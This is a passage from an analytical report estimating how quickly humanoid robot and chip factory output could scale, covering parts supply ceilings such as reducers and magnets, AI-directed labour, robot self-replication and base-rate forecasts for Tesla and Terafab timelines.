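At the estimated 0.09 robots per square foot per year, Tesla would need about 11 million square feet to make the million robots a year it wants to build at Fremont. That is nearly four times the area of Ford's Louisville plant, and Tesla plans to fit production into the space that two car models used. Musk's long-term target for a second factory in Texas is 10 million robots a year, which would require one site to make as many as all 20 factories in Denain and Rivière's calculation. A humanoid is much smaller than a car, so Tesla may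 be able to make more robots per square foot than the estimate assumes, but its plans would require several times more.

Denain and Rivière assume that building the factories would take 2,000 workers each, or 40,000 for all 20. Based on battery and car plants, they estimate that running the factories would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people. The number would be higher at RoboFab's planned ratio of 500 employees to 70,000 square feet, which gives about 790,000 people for 110 million square feet.

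Large factories need fewer workers per robot, so 790,000 is probably too high. But 120,000 seems too low, because each worker would have to build 83 robots a year, while RoboFab would produce only 20 per worker even if it met its full target. The actual number could easily be several hundred thousand, not counting workers who make parts. China could probably find that many workers. In the United States, 790,000 would be about 6 percent of all manufacturing jobs at the end of 2019.

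### What the main parts do

Actuators, which combine a motor with gearing and sensors, move a robot's joints and limbs. They make up 40 to 60 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. McKinsey adds that suppliers of many of the most critical parts are still in the early stages of preparing for large-scale production.

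Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force. A reducer is a precision gearbox that trades speed for torque. If its ratio is N, then

joint speed = motor speed ÷ N

joint torque = motor torque × N × efficiency

With a 100:1 reducer, a motor that turns 3,000 times a minute with 1 newton-metre of torque would turn a joint 30 times a minute with somewhat less than 100 newton-metres, because of friction.

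humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026) gives typical ratios of 50:1 to 160:1 for arms and 5:1 to 10:1 for legs. The high ratio makes an arm stiff and precise. With a low ratio, an outside force can push the joint back, which helps a leg absorb the shock of each step.

Robots use three main kinds of reducer. Planetary reducers, in which small gears circle a central one, carry heavy loads in joints such as the thigh. Cycloidal reducers use a disc that wobbles inside a ring of pins, and they are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers use a thin metal cup that flexes as it turns, and they are compact enough for wrists and fingers.

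Some robot joints need a straight push instead of a rotation. A planetary roller screw produces that push by turning a threaded shaft inside a set of threaded rollers. The rollers spread the load over many points of contact, so a small screw can move a heavy leg. Ball screws and lead screws do the same job, but ball screws carry less load and lead screws have more friction.

A torque sensor measures the twisting force on a joint, usually from the tiny deformation of a piece of metal. This lets the robot grip an egg without crushing it, or stop when its arm hits a person. Encoders measure the angle of each joint.

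### Where the parts run out

Denain and Rivière calculate how many humanoids the world's current output of each part could support:

ceiling = the smallest of (annual output of a part ÷ number per robot)

The model humanoid uses 6 planetary reducers and 4 cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of each type is enough for 500,000 robots. It also makes about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, enough for a million robots. The next table includes other parts and the growth in output that making 10 million humanoids a year would require.

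| Part | Humanoids a year from current output | Growth needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20 times |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10 times |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 8 times |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 6.7 times |
| Ball screws or lead screws | 2.5 million | 4 times |
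| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7 times |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2 times |

Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are not in the table because the world already makes far more of them than robots could use. A million humanoids would need less than 0.1 percent of the cameras the world makes. But if factories made 10 million humanoids a year, suppliers of nearly every part that moves or senses a joint would have to expand, including suppliers of some parts that look plentiful today.

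The ceilings assume that humanoid makers get the world's entire supply of parts, which won't happen while other machines need the same ones. For instance, if other buyers kept 80 percent of the planetary reducers, the ceiling would be 100,000 humanoids, and the industry could reach that in 2027.

Four-legged robots also compete for planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière's ceiling of 750,000 such robots implies that each uses 4. If H is the number of humanoids and Q the number of four-legged robots, current output allows at most

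6H + 4Q = 3 million

In their scenario, companies make 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 four-legged robots a year by the end of 2027, before any surge in demand. Those robots would need 3.2 million planetary reducers, slightly more than the world makes now, so suppliers have to expand just to keep up with current trends. But public data on these parts are scarce, and output may be higher than the estimates, especially if robot makers produce some of their own gearboxes.

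### The cost of better hands

The model humanoid has simple hands. Robots with dexterous hands need many more small actuators, and Denain and Rivière warn that this could at least triple the number of reducers per robot. If each robot needed three times as many of every type of reducer, the ceiling would fall from 500,000 humanoids to about 170,000.

The extra demand would fall mainly on small reducers. The ceiling of a million robots assumes 12 strain wave reducers per robot. Suppose both hands together add 50 actuators, each with its own strain wave reducer. Each robot would then need 62, so 12 million reducers would be enough for only about 190,000 robots. Denain and Rivière say Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in *each* hand, which on the same assumption would lower the ceiling to 107,000. The ceiling could be even lower, because finger reducers are smaller than most that suppliers make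 now. It could also be higher, since some hands use other gears or pull the fingers with tendons from the forearm.

Few humanoids seem to have such hands so far. AgiBot's spin-off AgiLink, which City News Service describes as a market leader, has made just over 15,000 dexterous hands, enough for about 7,500 robots with two each. Companies may not need them in warehouses and light manufacturing, where simple grippers are often enough. Better software also helps. Denain and Rivière cite the company Physical Intelligence, which has done high-precision tasks with basic grippers. A forecast of humanoid output should therefore specify the type of hand, because a million robots with grippers would be much easier to make than a million with human-like fingers.

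### What a surge in demand could achieve by 2030

Reducer makers can expand more easily than chipmakers because they work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and need no cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 under existing plans. Quadrupled output would supply up to 2 million humanoids a year. If demand suddenly surged, they think output could rise 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

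If reducer output had already doubled when the surge began, it would have to grow another 5- to 15-fold in three years, or by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 each year. That is fast, but American fighter production grew even faster during World War II, with government help.

In their scenario, the surge comes at the end of 2027 and companies spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves about two years of rapid growth before the end of 2030. The table shows their estimates of annual production by then, excluding any contribution from robots that build robots.

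| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need unusual luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | More than 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | More than about 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The "plausible" figures for humanoids and four-legged robots are harder to achieve together than separately because both use planetary reducers. The midpoints, 7.5 million humanoids and 11.5 million four-legged robots, would together need about 91 million reducers a year. That is 30 times current output, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider plausible. A forecaster who expects strong demand for both should lower at least one of the estimates.

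All these numbers depend on a surge in demand that may not come. IDC forecasts only 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Output would need to double every 14 months to reach that from Counterpoint's estimate of 50,000 for 2026, which is much slower than recent growth. The difference between half a million and 10 million robots therefore depends mostly on whether they become useful enough to attract ordinary employers, and less on factories and gearboxes.

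### Making robots without Chinese parts

American companies have an additional problem, because China dominates the supply of parts for humanoids as well as their assembly. Over 93 percent of the supply chain for UBTECH's new Walker S3 is Chinese, according to 聯合新聞網. Tesla also depends on Chinese companies. In September 2026 it approved three of them, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, as suppliers for mass production of Optimus, according to Teslarati, although they may make some of the parts in other countries.

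Reducers are the part for which Japan offers the clearest alternative. Nabtesco has long led the market for cycloidal reducers, and Harmonic Drive Systems has long led the market for strain wave reducers. Chinese competitors are now expanding quickly and accept lower profits. Denain and Rivière point out that these competitors also work close to the robot makers, which lets them test and improve designs faster than Japanese suppliers can.

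Japan, Germany and the United States have established makers of precision motors. But the motors usually contain rare-earth magnets, and China makes about 90% of them. These magnets are made of neodymium, iron and boron. They are the strongest permanent magnets in common use, so they let a small, light motor produce a lot of torque. Weaker magnets would mean heavier joints, which need more torque to move.

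In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Musk said that month that the restrictions had affected Tesla's Optimus robot.

Avoiding Chinese parts would also be expensive. Peregrinations, an anonymous website, cites a Bank of America estimate that the parts for a humanoid cost about $35,000 from Chinese suppliers. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts for an earlier version of Optimus would cost about $46,000 with Chinese suppliers and $131,000 without them. The $131,000 estimate reflects what non-Chinese suppliers could offer at the time, at low volumes. The cost would fall if those suppliers expanded, but until then robot makers or governments would have to pay the higher price.

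American magnet plants are being built, but slowly. MP Materials broke ground on a plant in Fort Worth, Texas, in April 2022 and made its first trial magnets by January 2025, 33 months later. It planned to begin commercial production at the end of 2025, starting at about 1,000 tons a year. In July 2025 it agreed with the Pentagon to build a second plant, which is due to start up in 2028 and would raise total capacity to 10,000 tons a year.

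If a humanoid contains about 3 kilograms of magnets, 1,000 tons is enough for roughly 330,000 robots and 10,000 tons for 3.3 million. Robot makers won't get all the magnets, because MP Materials also has to supply General Motors, Apple and the Pentagon. But if the second plant opens on time, American magnets could support a substantial number of robots by the end of the decade.

Robot gearboxes are harder to forecast because there seems to be no public record of how long new American plants for them take to set up. Denain and Rivière's figure of two years or more for a Western factory is a reasonable starting point. Wartime aircraft-engine plants, which also did precision machining, took about as long to reach full operation. But new machines can fail, as they did at the Mesquite shell plant, so two to three years seems more realistic than two.

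An American company that converted a car plant could be assembling humanoids within a year but might wait two or three years for American gearboxes. It could avoid that wait by buying gearboxes from Japan, if Japanese makers had spare capacity. Japan also makes most of the rare-earth magnets that don't come from China, but its magnet makers still depend on China for some raw materials.

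## Where the comparisons with the past break down

People designed, built and staffed the factories in the historical comparisons. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers will run the robot scale-up too. Advanced AI could make that assumption wrong and speed up production, but other differences from the past would slow it down.

Each difference mainly changes how long a plant takes to build, how fast the industry grows, or how much output a scarce input allows.

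| Difference from past cases | Effect | What it mainly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Much larger demand and more capital | Faster | Growth rate |
| AI that designs, plans and directs workers | Faster | Construction time |
| Robots that build robots | Faster, but later | Growth rate |
| Unsettled product design | Slower | Construction time, through retooling |
| Robots that can't yet do much useful work | Slower | Growth rate |
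| No suppliers at home | Slower | Construction time for the whole chain |
| Export controls | Slower | Ceiling |

### More demand and more money

A robot that could do most manual work would have a much larger market than any wartime weapon. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), calculates that a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about $0.40 an hour in hardware. He expects the total, including maintenance, electricity and computing, to eventually fall below $1 an hour. He thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

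In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. If an AI-controlled robot costs $30,000 and replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock, it earns about $263,000 a year and pays for itself in six weeks.

The payback time shows how eager investors would be, not how fast anyone could build factories, so it doesn't mean robot numbers could double every six weeks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that such high returns would attract so much outside capital that, at first, only the speed of building robots would limit their growth. Binder also expects investors to outbid each other for machinery and construction workers, so some of the money would go on higher prices instead of extra capacity.

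The wartime record suggests that money can speed up production only so much. The US government paid for most new aircraft plants, yet fighter output grew only 2.8-fold a year. A larger market could still help by drawing in more companies, but robot makers would lack the wartime power to take over other industries' factories. Market size alone is therefore a weak reason to forecast growth far above the wartime rates.

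### Could car plants make a billion robots?

Todd estimates what the car industry could produce if it switched to robots, using weight as a measure of its capacity:

90 million cars × 1,500 kg = 135 billion kg a year

135 billion kg ÷ 80 kg per robot = 1.7 billion robots

1.7 billion × 50 percent conversion efficiency = about 0.84 billion robots

He rounds this to a billion robots a year and thinks the industry could perhaps get there in under five years. His cost estimate assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 percent, so a $100,000 robot would cost about $10,700 after ten doublings. A humanoid needs about a tenth of a car's materials, so he thinks the cost could eventually fall by another factor of ten. He then doubles the result to about $2,000, in case the parts for fine movement stay hard to make.

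Todd started from output of 10,000 robots a year. Reaching a billion in five years would take tenfold growth every year, and none of the wartime industries in Denain and Rivière's table grew even fivefold. Starting from the August 2026 rate of about 64,000 a year would still require almost sevenfold growth a year.

Todd thinks the scale-up would take much longer if companies couldn't use car plants. If output doubled once a year, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years. Starting from the August 2026 rate, it would take about 14 years at that pace, or a little over nine if output kept doubling every eight months.

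If half the car industry kept making cars for the people who still want them, Todd's estimate would halve to about 420 million robots, which is still an enormous number. A more serious problem with the estimate is that weight is a poor measure of manufacturing work. Much of a car's weight is in large, simple pieces such as body panels, while a humanoid packs dozens of motors, gears and sensors into 80 kg. Making a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 times as many planetary reducers as the world now makes. Assuming a 2 kWh battery in each, the robots would also need 2 billion kWh of batteries a year, which is the world's entire output by Denain and Rivière's figures.

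A calculation based on floor space also gives a much lower number. At about 0.1 cars per square foot a year, making 90 million cars a year takes roughly 900 million square feet. If the whole car industry used that space to make robots at the rate expected of Agility's RoboFab, 0.09 to 0.14 per square foot a year, it could make 80 to 130 million a year. Todd's estimate is about ten times higher because it assumes that a plant can make roughly nine robots in place of each car.

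When Todd asked people who knew manufacturing to comment, one reader replied that the supply of parts usually limits output more than the factory does, and that each robot would need time for testing and calibration. The reader expected the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years, citing medical robots and chipmaking equipment that people still build by hand. But some of those machines cost $3 million, while Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, so the comparison is probably too pessimistic.

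A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* also expects a slow scale-up, taking 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. The speaker compares this to Waymo, whose driverless taxis work but will take years to replace most ordinary ones. Robots might spread faster in factories, where they don't have to share public roads.

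### Workers directed by AI

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could transform physical production in three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots run factories without human labour, and finally microscopic machines do the building. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate physical work later than mental work, partly because there is less data on physical tasks. They also expect the physical changes to go more slowly than progress in AI, partly because building a complex factory takes longer than training an AI model.

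In the first stage, workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise them in real time. It could also use the data to reorganise whole factories and to coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain from three sources:

- **Better workers:** AI brings the average worker up to the level of the best, for a gain of about 2 times.
- **Better firms:** planning and organisation improve to match the top firms, for about 3 times.
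- **More workers:** people whose office jobs AI has taken over move into manual work, for another 2 times.

Together these multiply output by 12, which *The Industrial Explosion* rounds to 10. Its summary suggests this could happen within a few years. It would be a one-time gain, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

Davidson and Hadshar's estimate of the gain from better firms looks too high. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Only about a third of the variation reflects things AI could plausibly improve, such as management. Closing a third of a 50 percent gap would add about 17 percent to output. Davidson and Hadshar compare average firms with much rarer, more productive ones, some of which may have better equipment,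 and they accept that AI would improve equipment more slowly.

Better workers also can't increase output much where machines are the limit. A fab's tools determine how many wafers it can process, so doubling the speed of its staff would not double its output.

Having AI direct workers could help more with construction. At ordinary productivity, finishing a fab in 13 months, as builders do in Taiwan, would take about 15,800 workers. If AI made each worker twice as productive, 7,900 would be enough, not far above the 7,000 that Intel uses. This assumes the work can be divided among that many people without them getting in each other's way.

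### Robots that build robots

In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. A network of factories could produce the parts for robots, the tools that make those parts, and eventually more factories, so no single robot would have to copy itself. The number of robots would then grow exponentially without more human workers.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways. The first treats manufacturing as a machine for making more manufacturing:

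doubling time = value of the capital ÷ value it adds each year

American manufacturing used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. At that rate, it takes about two years to add value equal to that capital. One estimate is that AI management could cut this time by a factor of two to four, but that other delays would offset some of the saving, leaving a year or less.

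The second method asks how soon a robot would pay for itself:

doubling time = cost of a robot ÷ value of its work each year

A robot that works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker might do $240,000 of work a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But its makers would also have to build new factories, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one to two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human planning. (Their essay prints both fractions upside down and gives the manufacturing totals in billions, but the reasoning requires the versions used here.)

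Both methods give a doubling time of about a year, but they don't strongly confirm each other, because both depend on large adjustments for AI productivity. The essay also ends its discussion of real-world conditions with a doubling time of "a few years", noticeably longer than its headline estimate. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* makes a more detailed estimate, using government tables that record what each of 398 American industries buys from the others. It calculates the fastest growth possible if robots and AI replaced all workers and companies reinvested all their output. With today's production methods, output would double in 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours factories ran. This estimate allows for construction delays and resource depletion. If some of the output went to consumption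 instead, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years.

Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. In the simple model in Part 3, let r be the new capital that one dollar of capital produces each year, and L the delay in years before new capital starts working. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = r × e^(−gL)

and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g. The table starts with r at 0.8, close to Binder's estimate for factories running most of the time, and then doubles it.

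| Delay before new capital works | Doubling time, r = 0.8 | Doubling time, r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 14 months | 8 months |
| 24 months | 22 months | 15 months |

Doubling the productivity of capital halves an industry's doubling time if there is no construction delay, but cuts it by only about 30 percent if the delay is two years. Fabs take much longer to build than robot plants, so chip manufacturing would gain less than robot manufacturing from AI that made machines more productive, and more from AI that sped up construction.

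Readers of Part 1 raised the related objection that leading-edge chips might limit the whole process, because the industry is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips need only a small share of the economy's capital and that companies could start building more fabs to make up for long construction times. He conceded that the limit might be hidden inside a larger sector in his data. The objection is strongest in the early years, when one company supplies the lithography machines and nobody can quickly buy a substitute.

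Robots also need chips. Binder uses a central estimate that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations per second, and that an eight-chip server supplies about 30 times that. On those figures, 10 million robots working continuously would need about 2.7 million chips, which the industry could supply. But the brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, the same fleet would need 270 million chips, and chips would limit robot numbers long before gearboxes did.

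### When would the feedback begin?

Even with full automation, Binder expects a slow start. The American economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machines to grow as fast as possible, so it would first have to change what it produces. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that energy output would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year. Energy is the slowest of the essential sectors to expand, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that, with current technology, it is the tightest constraint on growth.

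Taking apart existing capital and reusing it would bring the first doubling of energy output forward by at most a few months. This is compatible with Todd's argument for converting car plants, because robot output can rise quickly while energy output doesn't. But it suggests that conversions would boost the wider economy only temporarily.

Denain and Rivière expect robots to make much difference to production only after companies have deployed large numbers of capable ones. Until then, human workers can staff the factories, especially in China. American factories might benefit sooner because they have more trouble finding workers.

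Robots could remain unable to do some jobs for years. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could move to the remaining one. This holds only if those people can learn the remaining task in time. TSMC's trouble in Arizona was a shortage of people who could install fab equipment, and retraining thousands of factory workers would not have solved it quickly.

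Forecasters should also avoid counting robot labour twice. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes between growth due to ordinary manufacturing and growth due to robots reproducing themselves. If robots already help to produce the output in a historical growth rate, adding their labour again would make the forecast too high. The paper also calculates that the number of androids would have to grow 73.5 percent a year from 2025, doubling every 15 months, to match the human population by 2050. This is slower than the recent growth in humanoid output, but it would have to continue for 25 years.

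### Could superintelligence go faster still?

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. If the cost halves, the same effort produces twice as many robots, and the growth rate doubles. They estimate from other industries that this would happen after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If the first doubling takes a year and the rate doubles after every third doubling, the first three doublings take 36 months, the next three take 18, and the next three take 9. The robot population then grows 512-fold in a little over five years, instead of nine years at a constant rate.

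The third stage, nanotechnology, could be much faster because small machines can copy themselves more quickly than large ones. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a limit on this speed. They conclude that robot populations might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

Some critics think a limit of days or weeks is too slow for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Animals show what is possible, but they didn't evolve to rebuild an economy as fast as possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives even faster examples, such as duckweed, which can double its mass in under 48 hours. It also notes that an engineer can accept a large short-term setback to build something that speeds up growth later, which evolution can't do. These are good reasons not to treat days or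 weeks as a firm limit, but they don't show how long it would take to invent faster machines.

The same criticism applies to estimates for the next few years. One proposal is to start with wartime growth and speed it up about fivefold, and some critics guess that superintelligence could bring output to a billion humanoids a year within about a year. Reaching that output from the August 2026 rate would require about 14 doublings in 12 months, or one every 26 days. Denain and Rivière estimate that converting a single American car plant takes about 6 to 10 months. A superintelligence would have to shorten those conversions drastically while also expanding the supply of parts.

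Todd guesses that superintelligent help would make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. Disagreement over this speedup is partly about how AI would learn from production. If AI learns ten times as much as people do from each robot, but its costs then fall at the usual rate, it gains a one-time lead of about 3.3 doublings of cumulative production. If it also needs fewer and fewer trials for each later improvement, its lead keeps growing. No production data from a superintelligence exist to settle the question.

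### Most of the machines may not be humanoid

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Toward deep automation* that humanoid robots are a poor way to mass-produce goods. Factories already use simpler machines for most repeated movements, and humanoids would mainly take over jobs that remain because workplaces are designed for people.

His example is a product that needs 1,000 separate motions. A factory could use 1,000 general-purpose robots, each making the whole product, or a line of 1,000 simple devices that each make one motion. If a simple device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the line produces 1,000 times as much for the same money.

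Designing such a line is expensive, and Drexler expects AI to help most with design. He cites a Chinese maker of chess-playing robots, whose head told the BBC that the robot's arm would have pushed the price to about $40,000, but that AI-assisted engineering brought the cost down to $1,000. This is one company's account of a simple consumer product, and it concerns cost, not the time needed to build a factory.

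Specialised machines are less useful while a product is still changing. A line of 1,000 fixed devices could fail on a new robot design, as the machines at the Mesquite plant did on a newer shell. General-purpose robots may therefore be useful in early production and on construction sites, with specialised lines taking over once the design stops changing.

Davidson and Hadshar also expect more specialised robots to replace humanoids over time. Binder imagines robotic arms, automated cranes and self-driving excavators doing most of the work. A forecast of humanoid output could then be too high even if automation spreads faster than expected, because buyers would choose other machines.

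### An unfinished product

American carmakers began the war with aircraft designs that had already flown, while robot makers would have to scale up a product they are still changing. Hannover Messe's *Robotics as an intermediary between AI in code and AI in results* describes high early costs when companies add AI to robots, because they have to deal with drifting sensors, poorly fitting grippers, safety distances and spare parts. If companies skip that work, AI may create new bottlenecks.

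Robots may also wear out quickly. Todd assumes a life of three years, so an industry that made 10 million a year could never keep more than about 30 million in use. After three years, its entire output would go to replacing old robots. Cars last much longer, so a car fleet can keep growing for longer at the same annual output.

A bigger source of delay is that robots can't yet do most of the jobs that would create the demand. Epoch AI describes current industrial robots as narrow machines, such as an arm that welds the same joint thousands of times. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* explains that language models could learn from the enormous amount of text that already existed, while robots have no comparable record of physical experience to learn from. Gathering that experience is slow, and mistakes can be costly. Google once set up a group of robot arms to practise around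 the clock, but later shut the project down.

Making more robots could help with this problem. Figure reports that it has delivered more than 350 of its latest humanoids and uses its growing fleet to collect training data. AI can also improve robot software directly. *Import AI 463* (Clark, 2026) describes NVIDIA's ENPIRE project, in which AI coding agents improve robots' control programs by testing them on real machines. Groups of eight agents found good solutions sooner than smaller groups. But the robots spent more time idle as their number grew, because the agents had to stop to read logs, write code and fix errors.

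If the necessary capabilities arrive later, so does the surge in demand, and output grows at its ordinary rate until then. In Denain and Rivière's scenario, a surge at the end of 2027 that raised growth to the rate of American wartime tank production would bring output to about 18 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. If the surge came two years later, output would reach only 5.7 million a year by the same date.

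Forecasts for factory equipment don't show such a surge. The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived* cites a projection by the consultancy Roland Berger that inflation-adjusted sales of industrial automation equipment will grow 3–4 percent in 2026 and 6–7 percent a year for the rest of the decade. Such forecasts suggest that analysts don't expect a breakthrough to transform orders soon, though they could easily miss one.

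### Missing suppliers and export controls

A country that wants to make robots at home may also have to build the supply chain for them. An established car factory is surrounded by companies that make motors, pumps and seats, and by the companies that supply them with parts. Chinese robot makers have similar networks nearby. An American company starting without one could open its plant on time and still have too few parts.

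How long a scale-up takes depends on whether suppliers expand at the same time. If a robot maker and two levels of supplier each need 12 months, they can all be ready in a year by starting together. If each waits for firm orders from the company above it, the last supplier will be ready after three years. AI could help plan the expansion, but it couldn't make a small supplier risk its money on orders that might not come.

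Export controls affect how much a manufacturer can produce more than how fast it can build factories. China's licences for rare-earth magnets can limit how many motors a foreign robot maker produces, however many factories it has. Controls can also apply to the AI that directs a factory. According to Binder, the US government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model days after its release. A foreign manufacturer that relied on an American model could lose access in the middle of a project.

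Over a longer period, a restriction can lead to new supply. Japan's seizure of natural rubber led the United States to build a synthetic rubber industry, though this took years. The same could happen with magnets and gearboxes, so a forecaster might lower the ceiling for the next two or three years without assuming it will stay low.

### How much could AI take off a chip factory?

AI can shorten a project only to the extent that it speeds up the stages on which the finish date depends. If those stages take a share s of the total time T, and AI makes them k times as fast, then

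new total = T × (1 − s + s/k)

TSMC's first Arizona fab took 42 to 44 months from the start of construction to volume production. If stages that make up 60 percent of a 43-month project took half as long, the project would take about 30 months. If those stages took a quarter as long, it would take about 24 months, and if they took no time, it would still take about 17.

The table shows one way to reach the 30-month figure. Construction took about 20 months in Arizona, but how the remaining time is divided is an assumption.

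| Stage | Original time | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Building, cleanroom and piping | 20 months | 10 months |
| Connecting and tuning tools | 6 months | 3 months |
| Tool deliveries, test wafers and qualification | 17 months | 17 months |
| Total | 43 months | 30 months |

Construction is the best place to look for time savings, because the gap between American and Taiwanese schedules shows that much of the time isn't physically necessary. Binder thinks AI planning and robot crews working around the clock could complete large factories in three to six months. But his examples include Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, and a fab needs far more demanding piping and air systems than a car plant, so 10 months is already ambitious for a fab. AI could also shorten the design and paperwork before construction, which the 43-month figure doesn't include.

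Tuning fab tools is harder to speed up. AI could compare measurements and suggest settings faster than engineers, and it might reduce the number of test runs. But advanced wafers would still take 14 to 20 weeks to process, and some faults appear only near the end. Part 3 lists the time needed to improve fab yields as a physical limit, along with the curing of concrete.

Waiting for tool deliveries could also cancel much of the time saved. Suppose the tools arrive 18 months after construction starts. In the original schedule, that is before the building is finished, so they cause no delay. If AI helps finish the building in 10 months, the building stands empty for 8. Faster construction then saves only 2 months, and the total falls to 38 months instead of 30. To avoid this wait, the company would have to order the tools earlier, and ASML would have to be able to deliver them earlier.

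For robot plants the same method saves less time. If AI halves the time needed for 60 percent of a nine-month conversion, the plant opens in a little over six months. AI would add more output over several years if it also helped suppliers expand or made the robots easier to build.

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 that AI has shortened any of these stages. The chess-robot company reported cheaper engineering, and ENPIRE improved software on working robots. Hannover Messe predicts that the first savings will come in tasks such as planning the layout of robot lines. McKinsey's eight-week saving on a fab came from better tracking and management. AI could plausibly do that work well, but McKinsey didn't attribute the saving to AI. No chipmaker seems to have published a comparison of fabs built with and without AI direction. The 30-month schedule is therefore better treated as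 a fast scenario than as the central forecast for a fab that breaks ground in 2027.

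## Three forecasts worked from base rates

In 2026 companies announced three goals that forecasters can test against the historical record. SpaceX and Tesla aim for volume production at their Terafab chip factory in 2028. Tesla wants to build 20,000 humanoid robots a week by the end of 2027, and OpenAI wants to bring much of its hardware manufacturing to the United States within ten years. The probabilities below illustrate the method and are not published forecasts. They rest on small samples and personal judgement.

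### What Terafab is

SpaceX and Tesla plan to make and package processors and memory at Terafab, a single site in Grimes County, Texas. The chips are for Tesla's Optimus robots, its Cybercab taxis and SpaceX's planned data centres in space, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive Terafab chip-making facility starts to take shape*. The long-term goal is a terawatt of computing power a year. Musk expects his AI companies to have 13 gigawatts running by the end of 2027, so to meet the goal Terafab would have to add about 77 times that amount every year.

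The first phase, which is far smaller, will cost $16.8 billion and create 3,000 jobs, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas*. The figure of 100 million square feet describes the whole complex, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*, and the complex could take up to four phases and $55–119 billion. In the Texas Comptroller's *Recommendation for Approval for Limitation on Taxable Value of Property* (2026), construction of the first phase runs from 2026 to 2028. Separate filings put the second phase in 2029–2031 and the fourth in 2035–2036. Each phase could make chips on its own, and the owners will decide after each one whether to build the next. A forecast for 2028 therefore concerns only the first phase, and a terawatt a year is at best a goal for the late 2030s.

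Intel joined the project in April 2026, and Terafab is due to use Intel's 14A process. But neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay in the project, according to a warning in SpaceX's share prospectus quoted in capefearadvisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. Musk has also talked to TSMC. He denies that TSMC will run the factory but hasn't ruled out leasing parts of it to the company, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026).

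### Three start dates

Sources disagree about when construction began. Some count from 6 August 2026, the day the governor announced the project. Origo puts the start in October, citing data from the Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects. KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* reports that the county's construction window opened on 1 December. Despite that headline, county officials were still reviewing permits, and SpaceX had only recently applied for a plant to mix its concrete.

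The next table adds three historical build times to each date. The first two are VerWey's averages, and the third is the time TSMC took to reach volume production at its first Arizona fab.

| Build time | From 6 August | From mid-October | From 1 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americas, since 1990 (736 days) | August 2028 | October 2028 | December 2028 |
| United States, 2010s (918 days) | February 2029 | April 2029 | June 2029 |
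| TSMC's first Arizona fab (42–44 months) | February–April 2030 | April–June 2030 | June–August 2030 |

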